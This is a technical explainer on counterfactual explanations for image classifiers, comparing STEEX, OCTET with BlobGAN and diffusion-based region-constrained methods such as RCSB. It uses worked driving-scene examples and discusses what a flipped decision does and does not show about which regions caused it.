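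With the light's code frozen instead, the search ends at $C=1.16$ and $p=0.30$, and the decision does not flip. The search correctly stops short of the decision boundary at $C=2$, because the objective is 1.89 there and 1.60 at $C=1.16$. Changing only the car can still flip the decision if $\lambda$ is lowered to 0.05, in which case the search reaches $C=2.9$ and $p=0.71$.

The table gives the final probability of "forward" for three values of $\lambda$.

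| $\lambda$ | Both codes free | Light only | Car only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

All three rows use the same classifier, but an engineer who used only the top row would conclude that the decision flips only if both the light and the car change. The middle row suggests that changing the light alone is enough, and the bottom row suggests that changing either one alone is enough. In this example, the joint search flips the decision when $\lambda$ is below 0.625, the light-only search when it is below 0.5, and the car-only search when it is below 0.125.

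This matters for STEEX because Jacob and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the highest value at which searches over all regions almost always succeeded. That value can easily be too high for a search restricted to one region. A user should therefore try a lower $\lambda$ before concluding that a region cannot flip the decision. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the edit larger, which may take the image further from anything the classifier would receive in practice.

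### What a flip establishes

If a search limited to the chosen region succeeds, it shows that at least one change to that region's appearance can change the classifier's output in this scene. A single image is enough to show this, provided a person can see the change and the classifier gave the reconstruction the same label as the query image.

Changing a region in the same way may alter the classifier's decision in one scene but not in another. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use an invented classifier that recommends an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it recommends the cinema to a friend who likes reading. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would recommend the mountains, so changing the activity to skiing is enough to change the recommendation on that day. On a mild day, however,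 the classifier recommends the cinema even to a friend who likes skiing.

Amgoud and Cooper call skiing a "credulous" sufficient reason because it changes the output for one input but isn't guaranteed to do so for others. A "sceptical" sufficient reason rules out the original output in every case. Hot weather is an example, since the classifier always recommends the beach on a hot day. Amgoud and Cooper prove that methods which return the closest input with a different label guarantee only credulous reasons. Their proof assumes that each feature has a finite number of possible values. STEEX's codes are continuous, but it offers no stronger guarantee. A green light that flips the decision at one junction might not do so at another where pedestrians are crossing.

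A flip also doesn't show that the region had to change, because an edit elsewhere in the image might have flipped the decision too. In the worked example, the light did not have to change, because the car-only search flips the decision at $\lambda=0.05$ while the light stays red. A STEEX user can run the same check by letting every category except "traffic light" change. If the decision flips, the lights did not have to change, but if it doesn't, the question remains open because no search can try every possible edit.

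Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, ran both kinds of test on tables of income and credit data. They first let a search change only one feature, then froze that feature and let the search change the others. For each prediction, they tested the three features ranked highest by LIME or SHAP, two common methods for scoring feature importance.

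On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing one of the top-ranked features produced valid counterfactuals less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing only the features outside the top three almost always succeeded, and freezing a top feature did almost nothing to prevent a flip. The predictions could evidently change in many ways, most of which did not involve the features ranked as important. A street scene can be edited in even more ways than a credit application, so a flip probably rarely depends on one particular region.

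### Two uses of "necessary"

Some papers describe a flip in terms of sufficiency, and others describe the same flip in terms of necessity. In the driving scene, turning the light green was sufficient for "move forward". Mothilal and colleagues would say that the light's original colour was necessary for "stop". The two descriptions are compatible because the first is about the region's new appearance and the second is about its old appearance.

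Definitions of necessity also differ in strength. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) uses "necessary reason" for a minimal set of features where at least one way of changing them all flips the decision, though other ways may not. In its medical example, changing a patient's weight to "under" and blood type to O flips the decision, but changing the blood type to AB instead does not. Amgoud and Cooper reserve the term for cases where every alternative value flips the decision. By their standard, the red light would be a necessary reason for "stop" only if the classifier output "move forward" for every other appearance of the light, including amber and switched off, so one counterfactual with a green light isn't enough to show necessity. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that necessity and sufficiency also have separate logical, probabilistic and causal versions,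 which do not always agree.

Mothilal and colleagues suggest a measure between these extremes, the proportion of possible changes to a feature that flip the prediction. This could be measured for traffic lights because the generator that STEEX uses can take the style of each region from a different photograph, as Zhu and colleagues showed. An engineer could insert the traffic-light codes from photographs of a hundred other streets and count how many flip the decision. The engineer would learn more about the classifier from this count than from a single code that a search has optimised to flip the decision.

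### Why the original decision may have had other causes

A successful edit also does not reveal why the classifier made its original decision. Mothilal and colleagues use the concept of a "but-for cause", a feature value that, if changed alone, would have changed the output. By this definition, a region-targeted edit that flips the output always identifies a cause, at least if no smaller part of the edit would have flipped it.

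However, the definition gives an odd result for the buildings. Red gleams on the facades changed the output from "move forward" to "stop", so their absence was a but-for cause of "move forward". This is technically true, but someone who asks why the classifier output "move forward" probably wants to know about the green light or the clear road. The edit shows that the classifier is sensitive to coloured light on buildings, but not that this sensitivity played any part in the original decision, because the original image may have had no such light.

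The opposite error is also possible, since a region can contribute to a decision without being able to flip it alone. Mothilal and colleagues describe a classifier with three binary features that outputs 1 if $0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. When all three features are 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.5, so the output stays 1. Setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.4, and the output becomes 0. Each of these two features is therefore a cause in a broader sense, because setting it to 0 changes the output once the other is 0.

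A driving classifier that output "move forward" only when the light was green and the car ahead had its brake lights off would behave similarly. Given an image with a red light and a braking car, it would output "stop", and changing that output would require editing both regions. In the scene with the stopped car, editing the traffic light alone flipped the output of the classifier that Jacob and colleagues studied, which rules out a strict rule of this kind. This is informative because many people would want a driving classifier to take the car into account.

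### When the decision does not flip

A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. The classifier may ignore the region, or it may give weight to other regions that still favour the original label. The search can also fail because $\lambda$ is too high, as in the car-only search above, or because of the generator or the optimiser.

The outcome of a region-targeted search depends partly on how the generator happens to encode each category, including the scale of the codes. If the generator in the worked example represented brake lights with numbers half as large, $C=1$ would produce the picture that previously required $C=2$. The classifier and the set of pictures the generator could produce would be the same, but at $\lambda=0.3$ the car-only search would reach a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.30, and the decision would flip.

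The generator's range also limits the search. If the brake lights could not look any dimmer once $C$ reached 1.5 on the original scale, the probability would never rise above 0.38, and lowering $\lambda$ would not help. In the extreme case, where the user targets a category that is absent from the mask, the search changes nothing. This failure does not show how the classifier would respond to a traffic light if the scene contained one.

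The optimiser may stop too early. Adam typically changes each variable by at most about the learning rate per step, so in STEEX's 100 steps of 0.01 a variable can move by roughly 1 in total. With these settings, the car-only search at $\lambda=0.05$ would stop at a probability below 0.3, before reaching the minimum at $C=2.9$. The limit is less severe for real codes, which each have 512 entries that can all change at once, but running more steps is an easy check.

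Mothilal and colleagues encountered a problem of this kind in their own results, where a weakness in a search method looked like a property of the classifier. On a loan dataset, one of their two search methods often failed to find several different counterfactuals for the same input. Their measure of sufficiency goes up when a search fails with a feature frozen, so the frozen features appeared more sufficient with this method than with the other.

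### One code for every car

STEEX uses one code for all the cars in a scene, so targeting "car" restyles the vehicle ahead, the oncoming traffic and the parked cars together. If the decision flips, the user learns that some change to the cars is sufficient to flip it, but not which car mattered. Two traffic lights that control different lanes also share a code, so STEEX cannot test the effect of making one red and the other green.

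Zemni and colleagues observe that STEEX tends to change the style of a whole category even when only one object matters to the classifier. They suggest this is one reason its images end up further from the query than those of their own method, OCTET, which can target single objects. Sharing one style code across a category can also distort the result. If dimming the brake lights of the car ahead favours "move forward" but the same change to other cars favours "stop", the two effects may cancel out, and the search may fail even though the classifier responds strongly to the car ahead.

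The other limit is that STEEX freezes the codes of untargeted regions but still regenerates every pixel. Jacob and colleagues warn that these regions may look slightly different, mostly because of reconstruction errors. A user who compares the counterfactual with the query image may mistake such an error for part of the explanation.

These reconstruction errors can also change the classifier's scores before any edit. In examples from Jacob and colleagues, reconstruction alone changed one portrait's "Young" score by 0.28 and another's "Smile" score by 0.30. A shift of that size could account for much of a flip when the original score is close to 0.5.

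It is safer to compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction than with the query image. Both come from the same generator and the same frozen codes, so they share most of the reconstruction error, and the remaining differences come from the edit. Some of these differences may still extend slightly past the target region's boundary. Keeping the pixels outside the region exactly unchanged requires a different kind of constraint, which some later diffusion methods apply to the image itself.

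## What is missed when objects cannot move?

Whether a driver should stop often depends on how near the next car is and whether someone is crossing the road. A STEEX counterfactual cannot change either, because the mask keeps every object where it was. Suppose a classifier outputs "stop" partly because the car ahead is close. If STEEX flips the decision by dimming that car's brake lights, the user learns that the lights mattered but not that the distance did.

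Jacob and colleagues accepted this restriction mainly to keep the edits readable. They add that GANs that start from a mask are good at generating varied, complex scenes, and that the mask lets the user choose which regions may change. They left shifting, removing and adding objects to future work, and said that explanations using such edits should stay "simple to interpret".

OCTET appeared a year later, and five of its six authors had also worked on STEEX. Zemni and colleagues object that a fixed layout severely restricts the search and rules out explanations that involve the positions of objects. They also object that STEEX needs annotated masks, which are expensive to produce, but it needs them only for training and infers the mask of the query image. The restriction on the search is the more serious problem because better segmentation would not remove it.

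STEEX and OCTET are both designed to produce counterfactuals with few changes. STEEX rules out one type of edit entirely, while OCTET allows every type and uses a penalty to keep the number of edited objects small.

### A scene made of blobs

OCTET needs a generator whose code includes the positions of objects. *BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a GAN that builds a scene from soft-edged ellipses called blobs. Each blob has five spatial values: two coordinates for its centre, a scale, an aspect ratio and a rotation angle. It also has vectors that determine what the generator draws there. Zemni and colleagues treat these as a single style vector.

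A first network turns random noise into a set of blobs. A rendering step then places each blob's vectors on a coarse grid, and a convolutional generator turns the grid into an image. The opacity of blob $k$ at a point $x$ is

$$o_k(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_k-d_k(x))}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the blob's scale, and $d_k(x)$ is the squared distance from $x$ to the blob's centre, stretched and rotated so that all points on one ellipse have the same value. Blobs later in a fixed order cover earlier ones where they overlap, so a near car can hide part of a distant one.

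Lowering a blob's scale makes it shrink and fade. At its centre, where $d_k$ is zero, the opacity is 0.95 for a scale of 3, 0.5 for a scale of 0 and 0.05 for a scale of −3. Epstein and colleagues remove an object by giving its blob a large negative scale, and Zemni and colleagues count any blob with a scale of zero or below as absent. Gradient steps that lower the scale can therefore shrink a car and eventually delete it, and steps that raise the scale can bring an unused blob into the scene.

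Training uses only photographs and a discriminator, with no labels for the number, type or position of objects. Epstein and colleagues give several reasons why blobs still come to match objects. A single set of vectors controls everything inside a blob, which favours regions of uniform content, and convolutions act locally, so a blob mostly affects its own part of the image. The team also shifted, resized and rotated the blobs slightly at random during training, which stopped the generator from relying on exact placement. Randomly deleting blobs made the match worse. Some objects are almost always present in a given kind of room, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen, so the network spread objects over several blobs.

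The trained model could remove the bed from a bedroom, even though bedrooms without beds were extremely rare in its training data. It could also copy a ceiling fan to make a room with two.

Epstein and colleagues used 10 blobs for bedrooms. Zemni and colleagues retrained the model on BDD100k with 40 blobs, because streets contain more objects, and shortened the vectors to limit the model's size. Training took 17 days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Five numbers per blob, 200 in total, describe the whole layout of a street, and a search can change any of them.

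### Why absolute differences favour few edits

Write $\phi_k$ for the spatial values of blob $k$ and $\psi_k$ for its style vector, with a subscript $q$ for the query image. OCTET minimises the usual sum of a decision loss and $\lambda$ times a distance, where the distance is

$$L_{\text{dist}}=\sum_{k=1}^{40}\Big(\lVert\phi_k-\phi_{q,k}\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi_{q,k}\rVert_1\Big)$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Position and style have separate terms, so the search can move a car without changing its style. The user can also let only position or only style vary.

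STEEX penalizes squared differences, which lets every code entry with any influence on the classifier change at least slightly, because the penalty for tiny changes is almost zero. An absolute difference adds the same penalty per unit of change, however small the change. At the minimum, an entry has changed only if the slope of the decision loss with respect to that entry has magnitude $\lambda$. Entries with weaker influence keep exactly their original values, although in practice gradient steps may leave tiny changes.

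In the earlier invented example, the probability of "forward" was $1/(1+e^{-(2L+C-2)})$, where $L$ made the traffic light greener and $C$ made the brake lights dimmer. With squared distance and $\lambda$ at 0.3, the search changed both. With absolute distance and the same $\lambda$, only the traffic light changes, because the minimum is at $L=1.87$ and $C=0$, where the probability is 0.85. This holds for every $\lambda$ low enough to allow any change, because the light always has twice the car's influence per unit.

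The result still depends on how the generator scales its codes. If the generator represented the brake lights with numbers a third as large, the same search would change the brake lights and leave the traffic light red. The penalty also applies to individual numbers rather than to whole blobs, so it encourages edits that change few objects but doesn't guarantee that only a few will change.

As written, the distance weighs some types of edit much more heavily than others. Coordinates run from 0 to 1, so moving a car by a tenth of the image's width adds 0.1 to the distance. Removing a car whose scale is 2 adds at least 2, and shifting 256 style numbers by 0.01 each adds 2.56. Epstein and colleagues faced a similar imbalance when training a network to predict blobs from images, and averaged the error separately for each type of value. Zemni and colleagues say users can adjust the weights of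 the different search directions, which seems necessary for comparing position with style.

The penalty can also discourage insertions. When a blob's scale is far below zero, a small increase barely changes the image, so the slope of the decision loss is close to zero and may never reach $\lambda$. An unrestricted search that adds no pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would ignore one.

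### Recovering the blobs of a photograph

BlobGAN has no encoder of its own, so finding the blobs of an existing photograph takes a separate step called inversion.

Zemni and colleagues first trained an encoder $E$ to predict blobs. It practised on generated images, for which the correct answer is known, before they trained it further on real ones. Its prediction gives the rough structure and colours of a street but loses fine detail. A second search then refines the blobs of each query image by minimising four terms:

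$$L_{\text{LPIPS}}\big(G(\phi,\psi),x_q\big)+L_2\big(G(\phi,\psi),x_q\big)+L_2\big(f_M(G(\phi,\psi)),f_M(x_q)\big)+L_2\big((\phi,\psi),E(x_q)\big)$$

The $L_2$ losses grow with the squared difference between their two arguments.

- The LPIPS term keeps the reconstruction perceptually close to the query image.
- The pixel term compares the two images point by point.
- The classifier term compares their features $f_M$ in the last convolutional layer of the classifier, so that the reconstruction keeps its label.
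- The encoder term keeps the blobs close to the encoder's first prediction.

Zemni and colleagues removed each term in turn. The last column gives the share of reconstructions with the same label as the query image.

| Objective | FID | LPIPS | Same label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four terms | 53.3 | 0.423 | 91.3% |
| Without LPIPS term | 50.2 | 0.562 | 92.8% |
| Without pixel term | 57.0 | 0.427 | 91.4% |
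| Without classifier term | 54.4 | 0.415 | 73.0% |
| Without encoder term | 52.0 | 0.418 | 91.3% |

They conclude that the first two terms improve both FID and LPIPS. Their figures do not quite support this, because FID is better without the LPIPS term. That term makes the reconstruction much more similar to the query but slightly less realistic.

Zemni and colleagues kept the encoder term, even though it looks useless in the table, because some objects vanished without it, especially grey cars that blend into the road. A missing grey car hardly affects a score averaged over whole images, but it could easily change what a driving classifier should output.

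Zemni and colleagues decided against adding a penalty on pixel differences to the counterfactual search because it would heavily penalise any edit that moves an object. Inversion is the main source of unwanted changes, and it takes up 85% of the time needed to explain an image, which is about 28 seconds. Edits to generated images, which need no inversion, were satisfactorily sparse.

### Changing style while positions stay fixed

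In OCTET's style-only setting, the search changes the style vectors and keeps all 200 spatial values fixed. Of OCTET's settings, this one is most like STEEX, but it permits finer edits because each object can have its own code. For example, the search can dim one car's brake lights without changing the other cars. STEEX cannot do this because all cars share one code.

However, the style-only setting fixes the layout less strictly than a mask does. It fixes an ellipse, and the generator determines the outline of the object inside it. The vectors can even determine the kind of object. In a BlobGAN model that Epstein and colleagues trained on several types of room, one blob produced a coffee table, a kitchen island or a dining table depending on its vectors. A style-only edit could therefore change an object's shape, which STEEX prevents wherever its generator follows the mask.

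Comparing the two settings on the same street scenes gives the most direct evidence of what a fixed layout misses. For "move forward" and "stop", the full search changed the distance to the car in front, while the style-only search changed brake lights. Both edits flipped the decision, so a user who saw only the style-only image would correctly learn that the classifier responds to brake lights but nothing about distance. For the turning decisions, the full search changed both the brake lights and how close the cars were.

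These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. Zemni and colleagues evaluated the full and style-only settings. Their method also permits a position-only setting, which would have been a cleaner test of whether distance alone can flip these decisions.

How much a fixed-layout method misses also depends on the task. Zemni and colleagues ran a small trial on a classifier that distinguishes kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms. Its decisions depended on the presence of a sofa and the style of the chairs, but the search moved objects less than it did in street scenes. STEEX could have restyled the chairs but not added a sofa.

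### Moving one car or marking one road

A user can also restrict the search to chosen blobs. In one scene, the classifier predicted that the car could turn left. The unrestricted search reversed this prediction by moving the cars parked on the left closer. Zemni and colleagues also reversed it by targeting only a yellow car, which the search moved to the left, and by targeting only the road, where the search added a double line.

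They infer that the absence of such elements on the left "heavily influenced" the original decision. But as with the red gleams on buildings, the edits show only that adding either element can reverse the output.

In another scene, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, yet the classifier did not output "stop". Zemni and colleagues targeted that car, and the search changed the output to "stop" by moving the car closer and making its brake lights clearer. Because both changed together, the image does not show whether either change alone would have been enough. Two more searches could test this, one with the car's position fixed and one with its style fixed.

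Zemni and colleagues then targeted inactive car blobs in the same scene. The edited image contained another vehicle with its brake lights on, and the classifier output "stop" again. They found this unexpected and suggested further investigation. The edit adds both a car and lit brake lights, so inserting the same car with its lights off would be a useful next step. This comparison is impossible with STEEX because its mask has no place for the extra car.

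### Explaining a map of the drivable road

The same search can explain a network that outputs a map instead of a single label. Zemni and colleagues applied it to a DeepLabV3 model that divides a street image into the vehicle's own lane, other drivable lanes and background. They took the network's output for a query image, edited it by hand to add or remove drivable areas, and used the edited map as the target. They changed the method only by replacing the decision loss with a segmentation loss.

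The resulting images differed in their road markings and vehicle positions. The network marked a lane behind broken white lines as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line, especially if the lane was also hatched. When a car stood in a drivable lane, the network could exclude the part the car occupied and keep the rest.

Movable objects also help when a user asks what would make a particular patch of road undrivable, because the natural answer is often a car standing on it. Zemni and colleagues say that the images "confirm" these rules about lane markings, but a few successful edits show only that the network behaved this way in those scenes.

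### Finding the right blob

STEEX users can type "traffic light" because its codes belong to named categories. OCTET's blobs have only numbers, so the user has to work out what each one draws. Zemni and colleagues did this by removing each blob in turn from 200 generated scenes and using a segmentation network to count the pixels of each category that disappeared. For six blobs, these were mostly car pixels. They then plotted the centres of the blobs over 10,000 generated scenes and inferred that blob 30 was probably a car in the middle of the image and blob 35 a car on the right. Resizing and moving the blobs by hand confirmed such guesses.

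The blobs' meanings were found to be consistent across images, so they need to be named only once per generator rather than for every explanation. But naming them this way requires a segmentation network, which OCTET otherwise avoids. Such a network has usually been trained on annotated masks, which OCTET's generator does not need.

Epstein and colleagues report that BlobGAN struggles to separate small objects from their surroundings, as with lamps on desks. One reason may be the opacity formula. With their setting for edge softness, a round blob's opacity takes at least 30 pixels to fall to half its central value in a 256-pixel image, however low its scale. If OCTET keeps this setting, a traffic light ten pixels wide has to be a detail inside a larger blob, so the user cannot move or delete it separately. The targeted examples that Zemni and colleagues describe all concern cars and the road.

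The generator also follows the layout only roughly. Moving a car's blob specifies where the new car should be, but the convolutional layers determine its exact outline and may alter what is next to it. Perspective is another weak point. A car that comes closer should appear larger and usually lower in the image, but OCTET treats position and scale as separate numbers. Epstein and colleagues also found that BlobGAN did not always separate perspective from an object's shape.

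The search also doesn't check that the blobs form a plausible scene. BlobGAN's first network learned which arrangements go together, but OCTET bypasses it and edits the blobs directly. Epstein and colleagues combined the layout of one bedroom with the styles of another. Random combinations had an FID of 8.1, and objects sometimes appeared, vanished or became disfigured. When they used the first network to find styles that suited the layout, the FID fell to 4.6. OCTET starts from a real scene and penalises large changes, so its edits should be less likely than random combinations to produce implausible scenes, but the risk grows as $\lambda$ falls.

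### Adding and removing named objects

Recent work on driving models uses general-purpose image editors to test more directly how an object's presence affects the model's output. *What Do They See?* (2026) creates one altered image per detected object by removing the object and filling the gap with realistic background. This tests whether a pedestrian's presence matters without a search through numbered blobs. The paper attributes any change in the driving model's output to the missing object rather than to the editing, which is reasonable only if the filled area leaves no visible trace.

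*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) studies driving models that produce written reasoning along with a manoeuvre. It removes the object that a model's reasoning describes as important, so different models may need different edits to the same scene. The researchers chose their removal method by asking people to judge the results. This was a sensible precaution, because a model's reaction to an editing error could be mistaken for a reaction to the missing object.

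*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) also allows additions. A vision-language model proposes at most one edit per scene from a fixed list, which includes adding or removing a pedestrian, changing a traffic light's colour and moving a stop sign. The researchers then trace the edit's effect through the driving model's internal features to its planned route.

In all three cases, the edit is chosen before the driving model processes the altered image. The edit can therefore show whether a pedestrian's presence affects the output, but there is no search for the distance at which the effect begins. OCTET's gradient steps can search for that distance if the generator has a blob for the pedestrian.

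## How do diffusion methods confine changes to part of an image?

Several diffusion methods divide the image into a region that may change and surroundings whose pixels must keep their original values. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues call the results region-constrained explanations in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*. Fixing the surrounding pixels avoids a problem with STEEX, where reconstruction errors can change how the rest of the street looks even when the user targets only the traffic lights.

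A region-constrained method preserves the pixels outside the region exactly but places no limit on what appears inside, so an object there may change shape or disappear. Given a box around a red traffic light, the method might turn the light green, shrink it or replace it with leaves. It could also put a pedestrian on an empty kerb. STEEX cannot do this because it holds outlines in place across the whole image and lets only colour and texture vary.

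The fixed surroundings also limit the edit. If the editable region covers a pedestrian but not her shadow, the generator must either keep a figure there or leave a shadow with nothing to cast it.

### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates how to change the current noisy image $x_t$ so that it becomes more probable. This direction is the gradient of $\log p(x_t)$, known as the score. To generate an image of class $y$, the process needs the gradient of $\log p(x_t\mid y)$ instead, which Bayes' rule splits into two terms:

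$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term, and a classifier supplies the second, which is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class. Adding the second term at every step is called classifier guidance. Multiplying this term by a number $s$, the guidance scale, strengthens or weakens the classifier's influence.

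The formula requires a classifier that can label noisy images. Developers of image generators train one for this purpose, but explanations made with it would reflect that classifier and not the one under study. The classifier under study was usually trained only on clean images. When an image is mostly noise, this classifier's gradient contains little information about objects, and following it can produce unrealistic content.

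DiME, which Guo and colleagues identify as the first diffusion method for counterfactual explanations, fully denoises the current image before every guided step and gives the clean result to the classifier. This is slow, taking about 1,800 denoising steps per counterfactual according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. FastDiME instead estimates the clean image in one step.

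ACE starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the changes look natural. It then marks the pixels that changed most and restores the rest of the image. Latent diffusion counterfactuals (LDCE) apply guidance to a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. They also keep only the parts of the classifier's gradient that agree with the class information already in the diffusion model.

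In ACE, the editable region is a by-product of a first, unrestricted edit. Sobieski and colleagues instead require the region as an input.

### Filling in a region to change the label

Sobieski and colleagues treat the task as inpainting, which means filling a hole in an image so that the result looks natural. They add the condition that the classifier must assign the filled image to the target class. Their method, Region-Constrained Counterfactual Schrödinger Bridge (RCSB), aims to sample an image from

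$$p\Big(x\;\Big|\;\arg\max_{y'}M(y'\mid x)=y,\;\;(1-R)\odot x=(1-R)\odot x_q\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the classifier, $x_q$ is the query image and $y$ is the target class. $R$ is a mask that is 1 at pixels that may change and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The first condition requires $M$ to assign the counterfactual to class $y$, and the second requires the pixels where $R$ is 0 to match the query image.

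RCSB's formula has no distance term, unlike the objectives of STEEX and OCTET, so any natural-looking content that flips the label is acceptable, even if it looks nothing like the original content. RCSB keeps the result close to the query image by limiting the size of the region and by including some of the original content in the starting image.

To fill the region, RCSB uses an Image-to-Image Schrödinger Bridge (I²SB), a model that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. A standard diffusion model starts from pure noise. I²SB learns from pairs of damaged and intact images, so it can start from the damaged image and repair it. For inpainting, the damaged image $x_1$ has noise in the region and original pixels everywhere else. In the deterministic version that RCSB uses, the image at time $t$ on the path between $x_1$ and the intact image $x_0$ is

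$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The two images are identical outside the region, so their mixture matches both there. When RCSB edits a bird, the classifier receives an intact branch and sky from the start. A standard diffusion model would start with noise over the whole picture.

The noise inside the region can still make the gradients misleading. Sobieski and colleagues made four improvements to address this and tested them on about 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They tried to turn zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) and sorrels into zebras.

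1. The classifier receives a denoised estimate instead of the noisy image. This estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, weighted by their probability: $\hat{x}_0=x_t+\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the accumulated noise variance. Without it, the filled region looked unrealistic and showed little of the target class. With it, a shape resembling a sorrel appeared.
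2. The gradients pass through the update rule of the Adam optimiser, which smooths them by keeping running averages of their values and squares. In the example that Sobieski and colleagues show, this filled in missing parts of the horse.
3. RCSB divides every gradient by the length of the first one, so guidance begins at a standard strength. This reduced the remaining artefacts and improved the colours.
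4. The process starts late, at a time $\tau$ below 1. With $\tau=0.6$, the region initially contains 40% original image and 60% noise. Early steps mostly determine the structure of objects and later steps the details, so a late start preserves more of the original structure.

FID improved with every addition. Some of the improvement from the late start was to be expected, because Sobieski and colleagues calculated FID against the original images, and a late start keeps more of those images' content.

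Each step of RCSB combines the guided image with the denoised estimate:

$$\bar{x}_n=x_n+s\,\frac{\bar{g}_n}{\lVert\bar{g}_N\rVert},\qquad x_{n-1}=\mu_{n-1}\,\hat{x}_0+(1-\mu_{n-1})\,\bar{x}_n$$

The steps count down from $N$ to 1, and $\bar{g}_n$ is the smoothed gradient. The weight $\mu$ rises to 1 by the last step, so the classifier's direct influence fades. With 100 equal steps and a constant rate of noise, the guided image would have a weight of 0.99 in the first step, 0.5 in the second-to-last and 0 in the last. Sobieski and colleagues wanted the classifier to have little influence at the end to avoid adversarial changes.

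They say that I²SB leaves the surroundings unchanged, but their pseudocode has no separate step that copies the original pixels back. A user who needs the surroundings to be identical should compare the output with the original image.

### How much the bridge contributes

RCSB combines a way of guiding generation with a model trained for inpainting. To separate their effects, Sobieski and colleagues applied the same guidance and automatic region selection to RePaint, MCG and DDRM, three inpainting methods based on standard diffusion models. The table gives the FID for three pairs of ImageNet classes, with edits in both directions. The ranges for RCSB cover regions that occupy 10%, 20% or 30% of the image.

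| Method | Images per pair | Generator passes per image | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RCSB | about 2,000 | 100 | 8.0–13.0 | 17.2–30.2 | 23.0–41.1 |
| DDRM | about 2,000 | 200 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| MCG | about 800 | 1,000 | 43.2 | 76.6 | 93.7 |
| RePaint | about 400 | 2,410 | 63.8 | 129.3 | 148.7 |

All four methods flipped at least 94% of decisions on every pair, so the guidance works with other generators. The bridge mainly improves realism and speed.

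It is uncertain how much RCSB improves on RePaint and MCG. Sobieski and colleagues gave each method 24 hours of computing time per pair, so the slower methods produced fewer images, and FID tends to be higher when it is calculated from a smaller sample. The comparison with DDRM is the fairest because DDRM processed about as many images as RCSB, and its FID was still clearly worse. But I²SB was trained for inpainting and the other generators were not, so the result doesn't show whether RCSB's advantage comes from this training or from starting with a masked image.

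### Three ways to choose the region

RCSB accepts any mask as $R$. Sobieski and colleagues obtained masks from attribution maps, text prompts and manual drawing.

RCSB computes its attribution map, a kind of saliency map, using Integrated Gradients by default. This method adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a reference image to the query image. Keeping only the highest-scoring pixels produced scattered dots, so Sobieski and colleagues divided the image into square cells, added up the absolute scores in each, and kept the highest-scoring cells until they covered a chosen share of the image. For a photograph of a squirrel, cells 16 pixels wide and a share of 5% gave a region focused on the animal's head. In a 256-by-256-pixel image, that share would be about 13 of the 256 cells.

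The second source is LangSAM, a tool that outlines an object named in a text prompt. Sobieski and colleagues prompted it with class names such as "zebra". In a photograph of several fruits, they limited the edit to the lemons, and making these more orange changed the label from "lemon" to "orange". The classifier labelled another image, of a volcano beside the sea, as "volcano". When RCSB edited only the seashore, the water turned a lighter blue, shapes like stones appeared, and the label changed to "seashore".

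Limiting the edit to an object outlined by LangSAM also protects parts of the image that the generator would draw badly. One photograph of a snake included a human hand, which diffusion models often get wrong. Editing only the snake left the hand intact. Large objects are more difficult because the I²SB model was trained on masks that covered at most 30% of an image. Sobieski and colleagues excluded images in which the object covered more than 40%.

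With the third source, the user paints a region with a brush. In a photograph of a cat, giving either the paws or the snout a tiger's colouring was enough to change the label to "tiger", so neither edit was necessary. Similarly, editing either the ears and muzzle or the paws and stomach of an arctic fox changed its label to "red fox".

In a picture of two cucumbers, turning just one into a zucchini changed the label to "zucchini". The classifier has to choose one label for an image that now contains both vegetables, so either answer would be partly right, though Sobieski and colleagues present the change as an unusual reasoning pattern. Editing the other cucumber instead would be more informative, to see whether position or size determines which label the classifier chooses. This test would not be possible with STEEX, because two objects of the same category share a style code.

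### Does the constraint support causal conclusions?

Sobieski and colleagues say that RCSB allows users to "infer causally" about a classifier's reasoning. In their example, an earlier method altered an image of a jay until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another kind of bird. It changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so a viewer couldn't tell which change mattered. RCSB produced one image in which only the head changed and another in which only the body changed. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that the new label is certainly due to the head in the first image and the feathers in the second.

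A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same pixels. So if two images differ only inside the edited region and get different labels, the pixels in that region must have caused the change. This holds regardless of how the generator works or how the region was chosen. Comparing a STEEX counterfactual with the query image does not support the same conclusion, because reconstruction errors may lie anywhere in the picture.

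However, the conclusion applies to all the changed pixels together. Giving a cat's paws a tiger's colouring may alter their hue, contrast and markings, and the classifier could be responding to any of these. It could also be responding to a pattern too faint for viewers to see, which the region constraint does not prevent. A user could repeat the edit on one paw to narrow down the location, but colour and markings would still change together.

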